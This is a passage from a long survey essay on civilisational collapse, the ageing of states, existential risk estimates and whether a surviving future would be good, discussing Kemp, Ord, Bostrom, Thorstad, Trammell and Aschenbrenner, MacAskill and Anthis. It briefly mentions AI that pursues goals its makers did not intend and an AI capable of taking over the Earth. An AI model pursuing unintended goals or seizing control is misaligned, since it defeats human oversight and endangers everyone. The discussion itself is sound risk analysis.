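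In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp says that power "tends to beget more power". In his account, the rich use their influence to become richer, rivals compete for status, and rulers take more from everyone else. Ordinary people then have less reason to defend the system. When a drought or an invasion comes, leaders are too concerned with keeping their positions to respond well.

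Wismayer illustrates this with Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food. Then the houses became less equal, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. Within a few more centuries the inhabitants had left. Cahokia, near the Mississippi, grew into a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050, with a priestly class that practised human sacrifice. After the first signs of instability, it lost half its population in fifty years.

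According to Wismayer, signs of growing inequality preceded decline in almost every case. That is suggestive, but most large states were very unequal for most of their existence, including the ones that lasted. To show that inequality causes collapse, Kemp would have to compare the states that fell with states that became just as unequal and did not fall. His list of causes is also so long that almost any failed state had at least one of them. According to Ikenberry's (2026) review of *Goliath's Curse*, it includes inequality, overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

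In *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025), Kemp says that "self-termination" is the most likely future for today's societies, but that nobody can put a date on it. Without a date, the prediction is hard to refute.

### How long states last

If societies wear out, old states should be more likely to fall than young ones. Until recently, researchers had little data to test this. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states over 5,000 years. In his book, Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at 155 years. But one Chinese dynasty lasted four years, and the Byzantine Empire lasted more than a thousand.

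The average lifespan of states doesn't show whether they become more likely to end as they age. If every state faced a constant risk of about 0.3% a year, whatever its age, the average lifespan would still be about 326 years, and 54% of states would last 200 years. According to Kemp, an earlier study of 42 ancient empires by Samuel Arbesman found this "ageless" pattern, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

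*Theories and Models*, a survey of theories of collapse, describes an argument for the opposite pattern, in which the longer a human project has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If this held for states, an old state would be safer than a new one.

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, supported the view that states become more likely to end as they age. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering that estimates the risk of ending at each age for those that have lasted that long. In humans, the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). For 324 pre-modern states in the MOROS database, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. Resilience's *States have a shelf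 life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result from a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 polities.

The age of 200 years is when a state's risk of ending stops rising, not a limit on how long it can last. Older states may also keep weakening despite the plateau. If some states are sturdier from the start, the fragile ones fall first, and the survivors' lower risk can keep the average flat even as each of them weakens.

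The largest problem is the broad definition of an "end". MOROS uses dates that experts generally accept, and an "end" can be anything from a coup that installs a new dynasty to the destruction of a whole political order. The Scheffer team's article, reprinted in the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, says that the ageing trend remained when they left out dynasties. Excluding dynasties helps, but it does not separate collapses from milder changes. Kemp writes that most states did not end in societal collapse.

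The study by Scheffer and colleagues does not identify a cause either. They suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. These are consistent with the explanations from World3, Tainter and Kemp, so the result cannot show which of them is right.

They also point to societies that recovered more slowly after each shock, as many systems do before a sudden change. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery took longer than the one before. But Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) notes that such examples are not firm evidence, because most pre-modern states left no suitable data. Scheffer told the magazine that it is unclear whether the pattern applies to modern states, because technology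 and trade may make them more stable.

*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one curve of rise, peak and decline to the territories of maritime, land-based and wartime empires. A curve of that shape will fit most empires that have already risen and fallen, so the fit is only weak evidence that a state that is still growing has to follow it.

### Regional collapses and recovery

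Optimists can accept much of this history and still reject the conclusion, because past collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. When the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from about a million inhabitants to 30,000, but the eastern empire lasted almost another thousand years. The Classic Maya cities of the southern lowlands emptied in the ninth and tenth centuries, yet Anderson (2020), in *Review of Understanding Collapse*, points out that the last independent Maya state to use hieroglyphs did not fall until 1697. Many historians now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse".

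Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Kemp. Wismayer reports Kemp's finding that by the end of the western Roman empire, people in its territories were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. People in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. In Somalia, where the government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% over the following decade and infant deaths by 24%, though school enrolment and adult literacy got worse. Kemp thinks historians have exaggerated the misery of collapse because most surviving records come from the elites, who lost the most.

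This evidence has limits too. People who fled a failing city for the countryside left few traces, so archaeologists often cannot tell them from people who died. Somalia also had functioning neighbours, foreign trade and medicines invented elsewhere, so its experience shows that people can do better without a predatory government, but not that they could manage without the rest of the world.

The Black Death was a harsher test because it struck much of Eurasia within a few years. It killed as much as half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover. But Europe's kingdoms, churches and universities mostly survived, and Europeans did not have to rebuild their knowledge from scratch. The plague also left fields, tools and buildings intact, so survivors had more land each, and employers had to compete for workers. Wages rose, inequality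 fell and feudalism declined faster.

Two of the crises on Turchin's list, the late medieval crisis in France and the Wars of the Roses in England, came during or after the plague, even though higher wages should have calmed these societies. He and Korotayev argue that better living standards do not end instability until the surplus of elites has also gone. These societies recovered, but England's recovery included a civil war more than a century after the plague arrived.

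The benefits to survivors of the Black Death may also have depended on a farming economy, where land limits production and fewer people means more land for each. In the growth theory of Romer and Jones, people produce the ideas that make everyone richer, so losing half the population today would eventually harm survivors far more than it did in 1350. Survivors today would also have to keep power stations, chip factories and vaccine plants running with half the specialists.

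### Whether an interconnected world would fail together

Kemp responds to the record of recovery by arguing that a regional collapse is now less likely to stay regional. He describes today's states and companies as one "Global Goliath". The closest precedent is the Late Bronze Age, when trade and diplomacy linked Egypt, Mycenaean Greece, Mesopotamia and their neighbours. That network collapsed in less than a century, starting in about 1200 BC. Even this collapse was not total, because Egypt and Assyria survived in weakened form.

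Tainter reached a similar conclusion in 1988 from a different argument. When a modern state fails, its powerful neighbours will either take it over or pay to support it. Single states therefore seldom collapse completely, but they all keep matching one another's spending, so he expected a future collapse to be global.

People today would also find it harder to get food after a collapse. About 90% of the Roman Empire's population farmed in the countryside, and many could feed themselves when the cities failed. More than half of humanity now lives in cities. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and their present yields depend on fertiliser and fuel delivered through long supply chains. Kemp compares progress to climbing a ladder whose lower rungs have fallen away, so each step up makes a fall more dangerous.

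Modern weapons could make a collapse more destructive than those of the past. A Roman civil war could ruin provinces, but Kemp counts around 10,000 nuclear warheads in today's stockpiles, enough to damage harvests and trade far from the fighting. He adds that new technologies could cause human extinction.

Connection also protects people, however. A medieval region that lost its harvest often starved because it could not import enough grain, while a modern country can usually buy food from another continent. The 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 spread quickly between countries, but scientists in several countries developed Covid vaccines within a year. Trade can absorb many local shocks and still fail badly in a large one, so decades of small successes are little evidence of how it would cope with a nuclear war.

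### What would change minds

World3's projections can be tested the earliest. If food and industrial output per person are still rising around 2040, both the standard run and its recalibrated version will have been wrong. If food and industrial output per person instead fall for a long time, while extraction costs or damage from pollution rise, followers of Simon would find it hard to explain. A fall caused by war would be weaker evidence for World3, because the decline it projects does not depend on war.

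Turchin's theory would lose support if wages stayed low relative to output, elites kept growing and debt kept rising, but unrest faded for a couple of decades. It would gain support if unrest subsided mainly in the countries that had reversed those trends. The most useful evidence for testing Kemp's and Tainter's arguments may come from the past. Kemp hopes to record why each state in MOROS ended and to separate true collapses from changes of ruler. If the ageing pattern disappeared once this was done, or very unequal states turned out to last as long as the others, the case that societies wear themselves out would be much weaker.

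People who expect recovery should worry more if each global shock takes longer to get over than the last, as happened to the Pueblo farmers. If several major grain regions lose their harvests in the same year and trade still keeps people fed, that should reassure those who expect the whole system to fail together.

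## The case that prosperity and the risk of catastrophe rise together

Many people who study catastrophic risk accept the optimists' account of growth, but they think the research that drives growth also gives people new ways to kill one another or to cause a disaster by accident. Living standards could therefore rise for decades until a catastrophe ended the growth. Tainter and Turchin expect trouble in societies that have already weakened, but an engineered disease or a nuclear war could destroy a society at its most prosperous.

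### One in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed four of the largest risks. He said which way each had moved but gave no new probabilities, because he had rounded the original figures heavily and none of the risks had moved enough to alter them.

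| Source of risk | Chance over 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

AI and pandemics make up about four-fifths of Ord's total. His figures are personal judgements, and forecasters estimating the same risks disagree widely. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and to rely on them only for the right order of magnitude.

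A one-in-six risk of catastrophe per century corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% (1 in 550). If the risk stayed at that level, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 550 years, and the chance of getting through a thousand years without one would be about 16%. But the chance of getting through the present century without one would be five in six, and in that case, if growth continued at 2% a year, people would be about seven times as rich by the end of the century.

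Ord lowered his estimate of the risk from climate change for two reasons. Emissions are heading for somewhere between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* objected that scientists now expect many harms to begin at lower temperatures, but thought the good news probably outweighed this.

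Nuclear risk rose because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation withdrew its funding for work on nuclear peace, which had been about 45% of the total. Ord had kept his original estimate low because nobody knew how a war fought with existing arsenals could kill everyone. That reasoning would be weaker if arsenals grew.

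The evidence on pandemics was mixed. Vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists kept making pathogens deadlier or more contagious to study them. On AI, Ord welcomed the interest governments had begun to take and worried about the race between large companies. He also suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. That now looks unlikely, given the OpenAI model's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

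### How small the natural risk is

Almost all of Ord's one in six comes from human activity. He puts the risk from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 per century. There is good evidence for the second figure. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to estimate how high the natural risk could be.

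If the yearly risk of extinction, f, is constant, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − f)^T. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so that rate is a likely upper limit. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

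Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered whether survivorship distorts the limits, since only survivors can carry out this calculation and our ancestors may have been lucky despite a high risk. When they modelled the arrival of science as a single chance event, correcting for survivorship never moved the limits by more than a factor of about two. They argue that if the risk were high, most species that survived to develop science would have done so early, because few would last long. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, those species would typically have a history of about a thousand years, whereas humans have a history of at least 200,000.

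The reply fails if intelligent observers need a fixed period of, say, 195,000 years to develop, because then every observer would have a long history whatever the risk. The authors find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to have been flexible.

Ord's overall estimate is about 160 times the 1-in-87,000 limit, although the comparison is rough because he also counts permanent losses short of extinction. If he is right, nearly all the danger must be new. The fossil record cannot show whether he is right, because our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

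For these risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have to rely on guesses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, Kennedy's lower figure would make the risk of extinction that year more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. But nobody knows whether the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone is one in a thousand or one in a million. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

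### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why the risk of catastrophe might grow as technology advances. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot un-invent a technology once it exists.

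Nuclear weapons are an example of what Bostrom means by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people today.

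Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could survive that, so the hypothesis could be true even if Ord's estimate of existential risk is far too high.

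Even a black ball that didn't help terrorists could give states a reason to attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by striking first. A technology that made submarines easy to track would have removed that protection. A black ball could also tempt millions of people to cause small harms that add up to a disaster, as would have happened if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

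Scientists could also make a mistake. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contrasts this approach with the mathematician John von Neumann's view that people can only adapt as they go, and suggests that even a few years of putting safety first could be valuable if powerful AI is near.

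This would not be enough against a weapon that anyone could make. Bostrom thinks preventing its use would require extremely effective policing, and that dangers involving states would require strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious, because treaties take years to negotiate and a recipe for a weapon can spread online in hours. But he accepts that surveillance could protect despots, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government.

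Bostrom leaves his hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is very hard to refute because the next ball could always be black. The urn metaphor also misleadingly suggests that each ball has a fixed colour. Whether a new pathogen could devastate the world, for example, depends partly on how quickly people can detect it and make a vaccine. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability can close once someone invents a defence.

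### The time of perils

The risk could stay high for as long as people keep inventing things. But many who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and either learns to limit that power or perishes. Ord hopes that humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low.

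The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much depends on this expectation. He starts by assuming that the risk never falls. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction in every century is r, and neither changes. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

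Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk, r, cancels out because a higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future it saves. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less on pessimistic assumptions. It is worth 0.05v when the risk starts at 20% and 0.5v when it starts at 2%.

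Thorstad tries several changes to the assumptions. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. If every century has the same value, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of v when r is 20%.

The answer changes dramatically if the risk later falls. Suppose it is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. The gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

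fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the perilous period, which never exceeds fv. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach the safe period. The table gives the total, in centuries of human existence, for a 10% cut when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
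|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from prevention is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. After fifty centuries with a 20% risk in each, the chance that anyone would survive to reach the safe period is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad concludes that people who are pessimistic about this century have to be very optimistic about later ones to call prevention astronomically valuable.

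He does not say that prevention is worthless. A tenth of a century of human existence is a great deal, and preventing extinction would also save everyone alive today. His argument is also weaker when people are unsure whether the risk will fall. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table a 5% chance, and otherwise expects no fall in risk, should still expect a gain of about eight centuries. To reject that conclusion, a sceptic has to think the favourable case extremely improbable or refuse to base the decision on small chances of enormous gains.

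### Why richer societies might become safer

Sagan and Ord mainly hope that humanity will grow wiser. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. It begins with a world with no safety policy, where the risk depends only on the technology people already have. The chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over the whole future.

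If the risk never falls towards zero, X, the yearly risk added up over all future time, is infinite and a catastrophe will eventually happen, however fast or slowly technology advances. The risk also has to fall fast enough, because a yearly risk that halves only each time the elapsed time doubles still adds up without limit. But if X is finite, faster progress reduces it, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. If technology stops advancing, the risk in this model stays constant forever, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Going back to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

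This gives no reason to think that X is finite. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

d × A^a × x^b

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and d, a and b are constants. Better technology raises the risk, and a lower x reduces it. A poor society has urgent uses for its income, so the planner sets x at 1 and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and eventually the risk falls. The paper calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

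Three assumptions make the risk fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

- The constant b must be larger than a. This means that if people kept their consumption fixed and spent all the gains from new technology on safety, the risk would go down.
- Extra consumption must lose its value quickly. A number η (eta) measures how quickly. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. It has to be above 1.
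- The planner must strike the best balance between consumption and safety. The planner may care much less about the future than about the present.

In the paper's example, technology grows by 2% a year, a is 1, b is 2 and η is 1.5. The yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. This gives humanity a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

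Their formula for the long-run yearly fall in risk is (b − a)(η − 1)/(b + η − 1) times the growth rate. With these numbers, the risk falls by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, because more than half of the growth goes to safety. The authors chose a and b partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version, concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Societies can also reduce risk without growing faster. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* notes that people worried about these risks mostly try to raise the share of resources that goes to safety rather than change the growth rate.

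The case for speed is also weaker if the danger comes from making new inventions rather than living with old ones, as with Bostrom's urn. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster brings a catastrophe forward without changing its likelihood. Speed adds to the risk if making several inventions at once is more dangerous than making them one by one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when the danger comes from new inventions, stopping altogether would be safest, and it is unclear whether faster growth helps, even with good policy. They place Charles Jones's model of AI risk among models of this kind of danger.

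### Reasons to doubt that the risk will fall

Nobody has measured whether b is larger than a for the technologies that matter most. The original 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. Bloom and colleagues found that returns to research diminish in many fields, and the same may be true of safety research.

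In that version the risk came from consumption. Thorstad objected that the dangers Ord worries about most come from knowledge, such as how to engineer a virus. According to *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, knowledge does no damage until somebody builds something with it, so it makes sense to tie risk to production. This reasoning holds for nuclear weapons, which require rare materials, but it would not hold for a weapon that anyone could make from common ones. In the 2024 model the risk depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection.

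Thorstad also points out that safety research can create new dangers. A technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing the technology would be a bad idea. In such cases, spending more on safety does not reliably reduce the risk.

The assumption of a sensible planner may be the hardest to defend. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer to leave the effort to others. In a comment discussed in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. Competition between companies can also create danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI as capable as people. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings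 such AI sooner, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on circumstances such as the number of firms and the rules they face. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

Growing wisdom would have to cut the risk by a factor of more than 1,600 to bring it from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them under one government would multiply the number of people their government cares about by twenty at most. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

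Sagan, and later Elon Musk, thought that settling other planets would make humanity safer. A second planet would protect people from an asteroid, but natural disasters account for less than a thousandth of total risk in Ord's estimates. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with passengers, and an AI capable of taking over the Earth could probably reach a colony. Distances of many light years might give people time to prepare, but humanity won't have settlements that far apart for thousands of years, and Thorstad's table shows that a long perilous period removes most of the benefit.

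Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. People who rely on this possibility expect safety to come from the technology that Ord considers the most dangerous. Such an authority might also be impossible to replace if it ruled badly, which is the problem Bostrom sees in a world government.

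## Whether a civilisation that survives would be a good one

Thorstad's calculations assign a positive value, v, to every century that humanity survives. If v were negative, the same formulas would make preventing extinction a loss, and a longer future would make that loss larger. The case for prevention therefore depends largely on whether future lives would be good. However, Fanciullo writes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that some philosophers think humanity's existence also has value of its own, apart from anyone's welfare.

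### Why people's intentions favour a good future

MacAskill is fairly optimistic that a civilisation that survives would be a good one. In a 2022 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours about his book *What We Owe the Future*, he says that many people try to do good for its own sake, but hardly anyone is an "effective sadist" who wants to produce as much suffering as possible. He therefore expects that as people gain more power over the world, some will use it to make the future very good, and almost nobody will use it to make the future as bad as possible.

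Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more general version of the argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They compare what future people will want with what we would want after long reflection. The two could agree or be opposites, or future people could care about things that seem neutral to us. Because there are so many possible values, values that drift are far more likely to end up unrelated to ours than exactly opposed to them.

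Trade could help too. In MacAskill's example, some selfish people want great monuments and create workers to build them. Altruists could offer them something in return for making the workers happy, and in a very rich society this would take only a small share of anyone's wealth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a civilisation able to settle other planets without destroying itself is probably good at cooperating. They also expect future people to have more knowledge and more time to reflect, and they note that moral concern has widened over history.

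MacAskill has less faith in reflection. He takes seriously the idea that people will converge on moral truth, as they have on correct chemistry, but he doesn't rely on it. He knows of nobody who gained power and then hired moral philosophers to help change their ideology, though he knows of many who tried to make theirs permanent.

Another problem is that the asymmetry covers only what people intend. *On the prospects of longtermism* accepts that people rarely harm others as an end in itself, but argues that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. A factory owner who does not care about the river will probably pollute it and is very unlikely to clean it by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that these side effects could outweigh the good people do on purpose.

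### What happened to farm animals

Factory farming is an enormous side effect of this kind, since hardly anyone eats chicken to make chickens suffer. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures, there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as people and about thirteen times as many farmed fish, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. The industry grew while human lives were getting longer and richer. MacAskill thinks the suffering it causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, in which case the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

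Anthis (2022) notes in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that optimists and pessimists can both use animal farming as an example. Farmers did not set out to cause suffering, which fits MacAskill's asymmetry. But people now know about the suffering and could end it, and most choose not to.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that factory farming will probably end or become much less cruel, because moral concern is widening and meat substitutes may become cheaper to produce. But meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. If cheap substitutes end factory farming, animals will benefit, but that won't be evidence that people care more about them, and the same society might accept a new kind of suffering if it were profitable.

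Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled the total welfare that would result if today's civilisation spread to other planets with its farms and wildlife. The result depended on how much small animals count. Weighting each creature by its number of neurons made the total positive, because happy humans dominated it, but weighting by the square root of that number made it negative. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a human by the first method and a hundredth as much by the second. The second method therefore gives much more weight to the suffering of small wild animals, which are extremely numerous and mostly die young and painfully. Changing other uncertain assumptions could reverse the result again.

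### Minds that cannot protect themselves

Anthis worries most about beings that can suffer but have no power. Past moral progress mostly helped humans, and people who already had rights sometimes had selfish reasons to support it, since extending rights can enlarge the workforce. Trade protects those who have something to offer. The workers in MacAskill's example are happy only because somebody else pays for their happiness.

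Future beings might include digital minds, meaning computer programs that can feel. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but if they are, their owners could copy them in vast numbers. Anthis suggests that people might use them for labour, experiments or entertainment, or threaten to torture them to extort something from a rival who cares about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that evolution may have made animals' pain stronger than their pleasure, while designers could give digital minds pleasant lives. Even slight concern for these minds might be enough to make designers do so.

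Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, focus on "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anthis cites Vinding among recent defenders of the view that preventing suffering, or at least extreme suffering, takes priority over creating happiness. On the strictest version of this view, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so a vast future containing some of it would be bad even if nearly everyone were happy.

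People who allow some trade-off between happiness and suffering still have to choose a rate. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. Suppose that a tenth of the experience in some future is suffering and the rest is equally intense happiness. The total is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if suffering counts four times as much, and 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 if it counts ten times as much.

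Bad treatment could also become permanent. MacAskill asks his interviewer to imagine that the Romans of the second century, about a tenth of whom owned slaves, had developed AI that could fix their values permanently. He doubts that abolition was inevitable. The Dutch had one of the first modern economies, but their petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that slavery would have lasted. He argues that many people came to support women's rights and animal rights at around the same time, so such ideas do not depend on a few campaigners, which would mean that moral progress needs less luck than MacAskill fears.

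The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could make any set of values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that people change their values during their lives, and that software changes and decays even though it could in principle last forever. If he is right, a permanent tyranny is less likely, but good values are also harder to preserve.

Some optimists argue that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to expand into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little, because the rulers most likely to cause terrible suffering are the least likely to decide against expanding. When they assumed that the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07. Anthis calls the argument circular because it assumes that people will use their options well, which is what pessimists doubt.

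Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined the scores in several ways. The expected value came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages describe how often different methods gave each result, not how likely he thinks a terrible future is. He wants people who care about the long run to move some of their effort from preventing extinction to improving the lives that would follow, but he does not recommend extinction.

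### Good futures that fall far short

The *Better Futures* essays, some of which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, take a view between these positions. They argue that a surviving civilisation would probably be good, but not nearly as good as it could be. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily, freely and peacefully on a restored Earth, and argue that even this world could lose most of its possible value through one moral mistake.

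Suppose people in a surviving civilisation own digital minds as we own software. This could be a disaster even if the digital minds don't suffer. If they outnumber humans by a thousand to one, and each has a life a tenth as good as it could have had, the civilisation achieves about 10% of its potential value, though every human in it is content. Giving digital minds the vote might prevent this, but if they multiplied quickly they would soon control society. Anyone who thinks specifically human values matter might consider that just as great a loss.

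MacAskill and Moorhouse list many other possible mistakes, such as misunderstanding what makes a life go well or sharing out the resources of space badly. To show how these combine, they treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03 and the best one in a thousand is worth 0.48, so the average future is about 7% as good as the best ones. This percentage depends heavily on the number of factors, and would be about 15% with three and about 2% with ten.

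*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that none of these factors can be negative, even though people could easily create a future worse than nothing. MacAskill says the essays are mainly about making good futures better. He thinks people are more likely to miss chances to create good things than to create terrible things. He adds that s-risks are hard to reduce and that many people who worked on them concluded that they were "clueless".

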